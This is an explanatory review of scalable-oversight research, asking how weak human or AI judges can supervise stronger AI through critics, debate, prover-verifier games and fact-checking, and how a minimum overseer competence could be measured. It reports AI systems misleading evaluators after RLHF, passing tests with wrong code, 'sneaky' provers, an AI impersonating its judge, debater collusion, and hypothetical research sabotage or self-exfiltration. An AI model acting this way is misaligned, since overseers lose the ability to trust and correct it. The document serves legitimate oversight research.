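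The human reviewers came from the pool of people who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On errors that ChatGPT made itself, raters preferred AI-written reviews to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because they didn't know the specialised software that some programs used. Shorter reviews reflect a lack of effort or time, so only the second reason concerns expertise.

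CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Its longer reviews listed more real bugs, but also more invented ones and more trivial complaints. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some of them. The resulting reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones. The reviewers could therefore tell some of the AI's false claims from its true ones and weren't just deferring to it.

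One CriticGPT comment was about a program that was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's location began with those letters, and CriticGPT pointed out that another folder whose name began the same way would also pass. An experienced programmer can confirm that in a minute. Someone who has never programmed might be unable to tell it from an invented bug. The study included no such people. A beginner who accepted every comment would have caught as many bugs as CriticGPT but also passed on all of its false alarms.

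### Learning to look right

None of these experiments tested whether training an AI on people's approval makes its mistakes harder for those people to catch. A commenter on Cotra's post thought the approach would most likely fail this way, by producing AIs that look good to their supervisors "without actually being good".

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model to produce answers that people approve of, affects people's ability to judge those answers. Wen and colleagues had people with limited time judge answers the model gave before and after this training, then compared their verdicts with the correct ones. The model's wrong answers were more likely to convince the judges after training. The researchers had not told the model to deceive anyone, and they used ordinary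 training methods instead of rewards designed to be easy to exploit.

In programming tasks, the trained model wrote programs that passed all of the evaluators' own tests but were still partly wrong. Its code was harder to read. It also contained fewer of the common errors that people usually check for, which would have reassured an evaluator who relied on those errors as a warning sign.

The evaluators' ability stayed the same while the answers they had to judge changed, as with the judge whose J turned negative during training. A minimum competence measured before such training may therefore be too low for overseeing the trained model.

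### Evidence without a verdict

Two more recent studies tried different ways of presenting AI help. The larger one, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), had people check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. The study's AI fact-checker searched the web, collected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a single person and 80.6% for a majority vote.

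The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is the answer-or-defer rule with the roles reversed, since the AI defers to people when it is not confident.

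Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people with the hard sentences, with about 70 people trying each. Showing only search results and quotations worked best. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and people did no worse than without help when the verdict was wrong. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the overall benefit was too small to detect. Showing two opposing AI reports, similar to a one-round debate, neither helped nor harmed accuracy, and people may have ignored the reports.

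In a further round with more ratings per sentence, the majority verdict of people with the quotations was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest, that brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. So people can use evidence from an AI without adopting its conclusion. But they were already more accurate than the AI on these sentences, so they weren't judging work beyond their own ability. On the other 85% of sentences, it was best to let the AI decide.

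The benefit disappeared as people improved. After more practice, their accuracy without help on all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations then made no significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full report with verdict and confidence made people do worse than they did without help. This is an upper limit on the skill level at which help works, not a minimum.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi et al., 2026) applied sandwiching to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The non-expert wants a website but can't write a professional specification for it. The system splits the job into small decisions about layout, business rules and so on, and asks the user to choose between or rank a few options. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". As in amplification, nobody has to understand the whole task at once, but here the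 AI splits it up.

The researchers scored each specification by the share of the user's requirements that it met.

| Model | No questions to the user | Free conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

With two of the three models, an ordinary conversation with a non-expert produced a worse specification than asking no questions. Whether a person's judgement helps or harms can therefore depend on how the system asks for it.

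But another model, DeepSeek-R1, simulated the non-experts in the table. It had the full list of requirements, and an AI graded the results. One real non-expert tried the system on 10 websites, and the specifications improved as that person answered more questions. The task also differs from most oversight because users are the authority on what they want. Stating a preference is easier than finding an error in work they don't understand.

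### A floor that deference would hide

None of these studies found a level of expertise below which AI help stops working. Most couldn't have, because they measured overall accuracy. Deferring to the AI raises the weakest overseers' accuracy the most, since even someone who knows nothing can match the AI's accuracy by always agreeing with it.

In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, a comparison group of ten people answered the same 48 questions by web search alone, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73% correct, as accurate as the people who had seen the answers, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points against 4 to 6 in the main experiment. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while the two worst scored 50% and 58%. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and wasn't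 part of the random assignment, but it is the pattern one would expect if seeing the AI's answers had pulled people towards its own accuracy of 75%, which would help the weakest and hold back the strongest.

The experiments found little relation between participants' ability and their results. In the first, accuracy was weakly correlated with scores on a test of numeracy (0.25) and a test of formal reasoning (0.15), but not with scores on two other reasoning tests, and neither correlation persisted in more detailed analyses. In the second, people with professional experience in law or medicine did not do significantly better. But few participants had such experience, and it would have been relevant to only some of the questions.

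To find a minimum competence level, researchers would have to check whether weaker overseers caught fewer of the AI's errors, or none. Some people in these studies clearly caught errors. Forty cross-examinations of GPT-3.5 succeeded, and some programmers deleted invented bugs. But nobody grouped the overseers by ability and compared how many errors each group caught.

Experience outside the laboratory hasn't filled this gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no research on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research. Even an expert would have to accept most of this output unchecked.

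## Can an overseer who is too weak be made good enough?

Developers who find an overseer too weak can look for a better one, train the one they have, or combine several. They can also change the job by making the AI's work easier to check, giving the overseer access to facts, or letting it decline some questions. Several of these remedies have worked in experiments, but they often need an answer key for training or an overseer that already knows which questions are too hard.

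### Looking for superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble better judges, or "superjudges". They draw on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, so they weren't just lucky. Their skill came from particular methods and habits of thought, and it improved with practice and in teams. Brief training in probability still helped ordinary forecasters one or two years later.

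But forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. Developers can only test judges on questions whose answers somebody already knows, and would have to assume that the skill carries over to other questions. Irving and Askell say that without such transfer they would have little confidence in debate. They think it is possible, because the ability to evaluate arguments may carry over between subjects even where expertise doesn't. They also suggest selecting judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, experts or people given more time. Comparing judges with each other doesn't require known answers, but it would also favour people who share a popular misconception. Unlike forecasters, judges also have to contend with debaters who are trained to win and look for whatever fools the judge.

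The human trials of debate haven't settled whether judging skill carries over from one question to another. Carro and colleagues had each person judge a single question. In one group, people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one, for example about a supersonic aircraft accident after a debate about American policy on such aircraft. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The difference could be chance, and even a clear gain would show only that a corrected belief carries over, not that judging skill does.

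### Training the judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge. Before training, the model sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants argued for the right answer only half the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from the trials by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. Its verdicts on other transcripts became more accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

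They then kept this judge fixed and trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to persuade it about stories the judge couldn't read. Training the model as a debater raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training it as a consultant made no difference. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while the trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters that did well with this judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned more tricks that worked only on the judge they trained with.

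This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training can rescue a judge from a cleverer debater, because the debaters' advantage was access to the story, not better reasoning. Their replies to each other also seem to have mattered little, since the judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases where it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. A judge that learns from people's verdicts may also learn their mistakes.

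Replacing the judge with a stronger model reduces some biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, changed its verdict 32% of the time when two answers swapped places, while stronger models from MiniMax did so 12% to 15% of the time. Engels and colleagues suggest that an AI specialised in oversight might stay effective against extremely persuasive debaters, because in their experiments stronger judges performed better while more capable debaters gained little. They also warn that advanced debaters might collude to deceive the judge, a problem that getting better at comparing their arguments would not fix.

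### Do teams need to talk?

Condorcet's theorem covers judges who vote separately, but teams can also discuss a question. Carro and colleagues had people each read a debate, then discuss it in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Weighting people's votes by their confidence, with no discussion, gave the right answer 65.3% of the time.

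Discussion did more harm in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had instructed some copies to hold a true general belief and others a false one. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for copies in the majority.

Discussion helped in panels that mixed different models. In panels of seven identical models, judges in the minority who held the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who held the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had different simulated personalities, so it's unclear which kind of variety mattered.

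Using different models as judges doesn't guarantee independent mistakes, though, as Kohli's nine models showed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also found that juries from several model families did worse than independent judges would have. Among small Qwen3 judges from the same model, the correlation between errors was at least 0.94, so even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent judges.

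The rule for counting votes can matter more than the number of votes. Many AI judges approve almost everything, and AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that majority voting helps only marginally. It recommends a minority veto, which treats an answer as suspect if even a few judges object. Suppose each of five independent judges approves 98% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. J is again the difference between the two approval rates.

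| Rule | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 98% | 70% | 0.28 |
| Majority of five | Over 99.9% | 84% | 0.16 |
| Any judge can veto | 90% | 17% | 0.74 |

The majority does worse than one judge because each judge usually accepts wrong answers. With a veto, one judge who notices a flaw is enough to reject the answer. A veto helps much less if all five judges miss the same flaws, and it does harm if some judges reject good answers.

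### Specialists who can only say no

Team members can also answer different questions. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers tasks that span more fields than any one person knows. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a difficult case but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. In the paper's method, each possible answer belongs to one specialist's field. Developers pick a specialist at random for each question and ask only whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. The specialist usually says no, which rules out one option.

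These rejections are enough to estimate an AI's accuracy. If q is the share of rejections in which the AI had not chosen the rejected option, then

estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 90%, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. An AI that is wrong on 30% of the questions picks the option the specialist has rejected in a third of those cases, because there are three wrong options. The rejections therefore reveal a mistake on 10% of the questions, so q is 90%.

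A rejection gives less information than a full answer. In this example, developers would need about 3.9 times as many rejections as full answers to get an equally precise estimate. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, they would need 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues used answer keys to simulate the specialists. For medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, the estimated accuracy was 68.8% from rejections and 70.4% from full answers. For Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, it was 26.6% from rejections and 21.7% from full answers. The researchers also used such estimates to guide an automated search for better ways of combining AI models, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

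Each specialist needs less knowledge than a single overseer would, but still has to be reliable. If specialists wrongly rejected 10% of the cases that belonged to their field, the estimate in the four-option example would fall from 70% to about 64%. Asking one specialist per question would also leave half of the AI's individual mistakes undetected, even if the specialists made no mistakes. And many tasks, such as designing a transit system, don't have a list of options that belong to separate fields.

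### Writing for a weaker reader

The remedies so far are meant to improve the overseer's judgement. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, instead tried to make the AI's work easier to check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became more accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways and its solutions became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check a solution made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from less heavily trained versions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

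In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions for a much smaller one (the verifier). Developers first train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then tell the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that convince it. Developers then train the verifier on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick stops working in the next round.

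In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, did the rest correctly, and got 75.

The main test collected nearly 16,000 judgements from human checkers. The checkers became faster and more accurate over the rounds of training. By the end, they judged the helpful solutions as accurately as those of the original model, which was much worse at mathematics. The prover had never trained on the checkers' reactions, so writing for a small model also made its work clearer to people.

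The method kept only half of the accuracy improvement that came from rewarding correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the difference at 60% against 80% of problems solved. They tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, a translator, rewrites the solution for a small verifier without changing the answer. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Also, when the solver is wrong, the translator has to make a wrong answer convincing, which is the same task a sneaky prover has.

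Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier, measured by the computing power used in its initial training. Training went similarly with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. For example, when asked about Shawna's father, it added sums of money and answered 385. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote poorly, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size.

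The smallest verifier's failure is one of the clearest signs of a competence floor in any of these experiments. But the prover stayed the same, so a smaller verifier also meant a wider capability gap, and the researchers can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. Size also mattered among the verifiers that worked. Separate provers trained only to deceive still found ways to fool a verifier a thousandth of their size after several rounds, but after the first round they found none for a verifier ten times larger.

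Both models also learned from an answer key, which overseers of superhuman work won't have. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clear writing will carry over from subjects with known answers to subjects without them, but they tested only one set of fairly easy problems. In a smaller pilot, people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on. The pilot had design flaws, and tiredness could explain the decline. But the sneaky prover may also have learned to fool people by practising on a small model.

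### When checking facts makes things worse

A judge who can look things up should be harder to fool. One researcher tested this with debates about three invented continents, each described in about a page of text. The debaters were copies of Llama 3.3 70B (70B means 70 billion parameters) and could read the descriptions. The judge couldn't, but it could ask an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model, whether the text supported particular statements. The judges were the 70B model and an 8B model.

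| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge sided with the liar | 8B judge sided with the liar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates. Both judges did best with no questions, although some of the 8B judge's changes could be due to chance. The 70B judge made no mistakes when given 20 questions, but this was tested in only 39 debates. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

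The researcher then looked at the debates that a judge got right without questions and wrong with them. In about 60% of these cases for the 70B judge, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had called it false. One such question was whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered that the text didn't address this. It answered no, and the judge then trusted the honest debater less.

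The 8B judge made a different mistake in about 80% of its cases. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the liar and took the oracle's confirmation as a reason to believe the liar's whole argument. Suppose a liar argues that a blockade weakened a country and correctly adds that a rival still controlled the mountain passes. The oracle can confirm the fact about the passes, but the judge still has to see that it doesn't settle the question.

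A better oracle might prevent most of the 70B judge's new mistakes, but it wouldn't help the 8B judge choose relevant questions. Evidence did help people in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, but there the AI had already chosen quotations relevant to the claim. Letting a weak judge choose what to check requires a skill the judge may lack.

### Declining to judge

An overseer who can't answer a question may still be able to avoid answering it wrongly. Irving and Askell regard inaction as a usually safe fallback, because people facing a possibly catastrophic decision can delay it and gather more information. They admit there are exceptions, such as a driver whose brakes have failed and who has to swerve one way or the other.

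Abstaining requires the overseer to recognise which questions are too hard, which people can do to some extent. In a study by Carro and colleagues, 61.3% of all verdicts given after a debate were right. Among verdicts from people who were at least 75% confident, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the verdicts. At that threshold, someone else would have to decide nearly three quarters of the questions, and a quarter of the overseer's own verdicts would still be wrong.

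Overseers sometimes fail without seeing anything wrong, so they have no reason to abstain. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to detect when solutions to science problems reached the right answer by a shortcut. For example, a model might find a number by repeatedly halving a range, without doing any of the analysis the problem was meant to test. Every step of such a solution can be correct, so checking the steps one by one doesn't expose the shortcut. The judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems that were beyond their own ability.

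Training could make this worse. If the AI is rewarded when the overseer confidently approves but not when the overseer abstains, it has an incentive to make the overseer feel sure. Even without such training, consultants in the technology trial made people more confident but no more accurate.

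## How could the minimum be located?

Most experiments so far compare oversight schemes. To find a minimum, experimenters have to keep the scheme and the questions the same while varying the overseer from clearly too weak to clearly good enough. They then have to vary the AI as well, to tell whether oversight breaks below a fixed level of overseer competence or when the AI is too far ahead of the overseer. Researchers have already tried many of these steps separately, mostly with debate.

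### Choosing the questions

The experiment needs questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds further conditions, and breaking any of them could make the measured minimum wrong. The wrong answer has to be plausible, or even an incompetent judge will reject it and the minimum will look too low. The judge needs some facts to check, or every judge will fail, as with the hidden coin. The debaters must know more than the judge, or debate can't help. A full proof of the answer should also be too long to fit into the debate, because otherwise the judge only has to check the proof and the opponent's replies don't matter.

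Human liars shouldn't give themselves away in ways that an AI wouldn't. In the game about the hidden photograph, the judge could tell both players to spend 15 seconds naming as many details as possible. A person inventing details would probably stumble, so the honest side would win for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

Irving and Askell accept that there may be no single task that meets every condition. Debates between experts in law or science are realistic, but suitable experts are hard to find, and many have only practised telling the truth. Irving and Askell suggest starting with artificial tasks and moving towards realistic ones. Because the threshold may differ between questions, researchers also need to use questions of varying difficulty and record every judge's verdict on each one.

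### Measuring the judges

Researchers have to measure each judge's ability on different questions from those they use to measure the effect of debate. Suppose judges who would all be right 70% of the time in the long run each answer 50 questions alone. By chance, about one in seven will score above 76% and about one in seven below 64%. If debate then brings everyone to 75% on the same questions, it will seem to harm the lucky judges and help the unlucky ones a great deal. This error makes weak judges appear to gain the most, so it could hide a real minimum.

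Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by their solo accuracy on the test questions. This matters less for comparing two schemes, as they did, but it would distort a measurement of the gain over solo accuracy. A separate test of competence could also cover more than knowledge. For example, judges could rule on recorded debates about an unrelated subject, which would show how well they follow an argument.

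Researchers have to recruit people of different abilities, but they can create different levels of ability in models themselves, though each method changes a different part of competence. Kenton and colleagues weakened their mathematics judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and keeping its replies under fifty words, which is rather like rushing a competent person. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the study of debates about three fictional worlds, varied how many questions the judge could ask an oracle. But extra questions didn't always make the judge harder to fool, so the number of questions isn't a reliable measure of ability.

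A judge may also fail for lack of practice. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a follow-up to the handwritten-digit experiment, deals with this by training each judge on the protocol until it judges about as well as its capacity allows.

### Five levels of judge

Suppose experimenters ask judges at five levels of ability to approve or reject proposed solutions, half of which are wrong. In the debates, one AI defends the solution and another attacks it. All the numbers in the table are invented.

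| Judge level | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with consultancy | Right solutions approved after debate | Wrong solutions approved after debate | Accuracy after debate | Gain over accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 50% | 70% | 78% | 46% | −6 |
| 2 | 57% | 53% | 72% | 64% | 54% | −3 |
| 3 | 64% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 70% | **+6 (first positive gain)** |
| 4 | 74% | 71% | 86% | 22% | 82% | +8 |
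| 5 | 90% | 87% | 93% | 11% | 91% | +1 |

Debate makes the judges at levels 1 and 2 less accurate and the rest more accurate. A straight line between the results at levels 2 and 3 would put the point where the gain becomes positive about a third of the way from level 2 to level 3. At level 5 the gain almost disappears, because these judges already catch most wrong solutions alone. This upper limit on the usefulness of debate is easy to distinguish from the minimum, because the judge's accuracy is high with or without help.

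Making half the solutions wrong keeps a judge from scoring well by simply deferring to one side. A judge who always sides with the defender, or always with the attacker, is right 50% of the time. If 85% of the AI's solutions were right, a judge who approved all of them would score 85%, higher than any of the first four levels scored through debate.

The estimated minimum also depends on what debate is compared with. At level 2, debate is one point better than consultancy but three points worse than no help. An experiment that compared debate only with consultancy would therefore place the minimum one level too low.

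Overall accuracy doesn't show which mistakes the judges make. After a debate, judges at level 1 approve wrong solutions more often than right ones. Their J is −0.08, so training an AI on their verdicts would make wrong answers more common. At level 2, J is +0.08, just enough for training on the verdicts to make right answers more common, although these judges would do better without the debate. A developer who wants a reward signal and one who wants accurate verdicts could therefore set different minimums from the same data.

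### Weaker and stronger debaters

These results can't show why the judges at level 2 fail. The judges may be below a floor, or the gap in ability between them and these particular debaters may be too large. To find out which, the experimenters repeat the debates with other AIs, keeping the judges and solutions the same. The next table, also invented, gives the gain in percentage points if the cause is a floor and if it is a gap.

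| Judge level | Original debaters | Weaker debaters, floor | Weaker debaters, gap | Stronger debaters, floor | Stronger debaters, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −5 | −3 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | +4 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +6 | +4 | +6 | +7 | −3 |
| 4 | +8 | +5 | +2 | +10 | +6 |
| 5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +5 |

If the minimum is a fixed floor, the gain becomes positive between judge levels 2 and 3 whoever debates. If the minimum depends on the gap between judges and debaters, weaker debaters make the gain positive at level 2, and stronger ones keep it from being positive at level 3. Real results might combine the two. The minimum might fall for a while as the debaters get weaker, then level off at the floor.

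If the debaters become too weak, though, the experimenters could mistake that weakness for a floor on judge competence. They can guard against this by checking that the critic still tells right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does.

Engels and colleagues came closest to this design by playing every guard against every opponent. They used a statistical criterion to decide when the results justified a bend in the ability curve. The criterion penalises each extra adjustable number, because a curve with a flat section has more of them than a straight line and so always fits at least as well. The same criterion would help keep researchers from seeing a floor in a few noisy points.

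### Giving the liar time to practise

An experiment without well-practised liars will put the minimum too low. The easiest way to strengthen a liar is best-of-N search, in which the AI writes N arguments and uses the one most likely to win. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) use this search as a stand-in for training both debaters. They regard success in such a test as necessary but not sufficient, since real training may find strategies that the search doesn't.

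*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* varies the pressure on the judge more finely by using quantilizers, which are agents that pick at random from, say, the best 10% of their options instead of always taking the best one. Changing the percentage changes how hard the AI tries to exploit the judge. Debate and consultancy get the same search budget, so neither has an advantage just because its AIs tried more options.

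Actual training can produce tricks that experimenters might not think of. When Kenton and colleagues trained an AI without a critic, it learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Telling a model to lie is not enough to make it good at lying. Kenton and colleagues instructed some models to give wrong answers, but training rewarded them for winning the judge's approval, so they learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. To train a skilled liar, experimenters would have to reward it only for persuading the judge of something false, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky prover.

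The honest debater needs as much training as the liar, or the judge will seem weaker than it is. Training the honest debater may be harder. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions accurately when its own verdict counted, so it could find the truth but struggled to persuade this judge of it.

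Kenton and colleagues played earlier versions of each side against later versions of the other to see whether their debaters were still improving. The win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of the training run. If the minimum is still rising when the experiment ends, the researchers have found only a lower bound on it.

People can't give enough verdicts for a long training run, so the liar would have to practise on a model that imitates human judges, and people would judge only the final debates. The liar might learn tricks that work on the model but not on people, or miss some that work only on people.

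### How many judgements it takes

The invented gains are only a few points, and detecting differences that small takes a lot of data. When accuracy is near 75%, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.75 × 0.25 / d²

where d is the difference to detect, written as a fraction. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. A difference of 5 points takes about 1,180 judgements per group, and 10 points takes about 290.

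Testing five levels of judge alone, with consultancy and with debate would require 15 groups. Detecting 5-point differences would take about 17,700 judgements in total, and detecting 10-point differences about 4,400. Varying the debaters as well would require more. Carro and colleagues had 507 people across their five human experiments.

Showing that debate helps one level of overseer more than another is harder still, because it means comparing two gains, each the difference between two uncertain averages. If the gains differ by 5 points, the experiment needs about 2,350 judgements per group.

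These figures assume that the judgements are independent. Carro and colleagues had each person judge a single debate, partly so that one debate couldn't influence the verdict on the next. Having each person judge 20 debates would be cheaper, but if one person's verdicts have a correlation of even 0.05, the number of judgements needed is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Asking the same model the same question 20 times would usually add even less information.

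Unlike a person, a model can judge the same solution with and without a debate, with no memory of the other judgment, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. If debate changes the model's verdict on 20% of the questions, about 630 questions are enough to detect a 5-point gain.

### A score that deference can't raise

Some of the necessary tools already exist. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight scheme. Its counterexample is OpenTrust, an imagined scheme in which the AI chooses its answer freely and the judge always believes it. Because current models usually choose the right answer, OpenTrust would score higher on judge accuracy than any real scheme with a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight.

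Their alternative measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it. In a separate run, an AI argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge completely believes the AI whichever answer it argues for.

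Their experiments used a version equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities, so the highest possible score is 2. If a judge gives every verdict with complete certainty, the score is twice J.

One trial used 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the debaters. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone. The score was 1.23 when the judge read a one-sided argument, and between 0.28 and 0.37 in consultancy, where the judge also questioned the AI that made the argument. The trial used only one judge, so it provides no evidence about a minimum, but the software is public and other researchers could repeat the trial with judges of different ability.

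The score also has limits, because it depends on how well current models lie when instructed to and it averages over questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge might let an AI copy itself out of the developer's control.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can reject a wrong solution without finding the mistake in it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five sets of questions for which experts have checked the solutions and recorded where the errors are or what is wrong.

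| Data set | Size | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mostly mathematics and science | A model inserted errors, and the researchers checked and revised them |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions | A model's own answers, mostly wrong, with clinicians' comments |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | Models argued for both sides, and at least two experts reviewed each sentence |
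| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 science questions | Experts revised model-written errors to fool non-experts |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | A model inserted bugs, and tests confirmed them |

In the programming set, a right verdict often comes with a faulty explanation. Each program has an AI-written argument for the correct verdict, and reviewers found problems in 323 of those 648 arguments.

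Annotated flaws could also help distinguish a judge's failure from a debater's. After a judge wrongly approves a solution, the experimenters could show the judge an expert's description of the error. If the judge still approves the solution, it couldn't use even a good argument. If it changes its mind, the debater had probably failed to find or explain the flaw. The experimenters would also need to show judges invented error descriptions for some correct solutions, to catch judges that reject any solution that has been criticised.

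Even expert answer keys have limits. Recchia and colleagues marked as unreliable 97 medical questions on which neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer, although clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. The sets are also small, and only the programming set would have enough questions for the paired comparison that needs about 630.

### What a safety case needs from the judge

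A judge who is more accurate with an oversight scheme than alone may still not be good enough to rely on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper's hypothetical system does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The company uses debate to train the system to be honest, and continues the training while the system is in use.

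Random errors by the judges should average out during training, so the developer has to establish a limit on systematic errors, such as those from a shared bias. Trial debates could supply some of the evidence for that limit. A model that imitates human judges would give many of the verdicts, so the developer also has to show that it doesn't depart systematically from their judgement. The model might deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the AI in training.

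The judges don't have to be perfect, because the company is supposed to use the system only where serious harm would require many bad actions. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions before the company resets it, and sabotage would require at least 50 bad ones. If 1% of its actions are bad, it will take about 10 bad actions, which is too few for sabotage, but at 5% it will take about 50, which could be enough. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system coordinates its remaining errors to do as much harm as possible.

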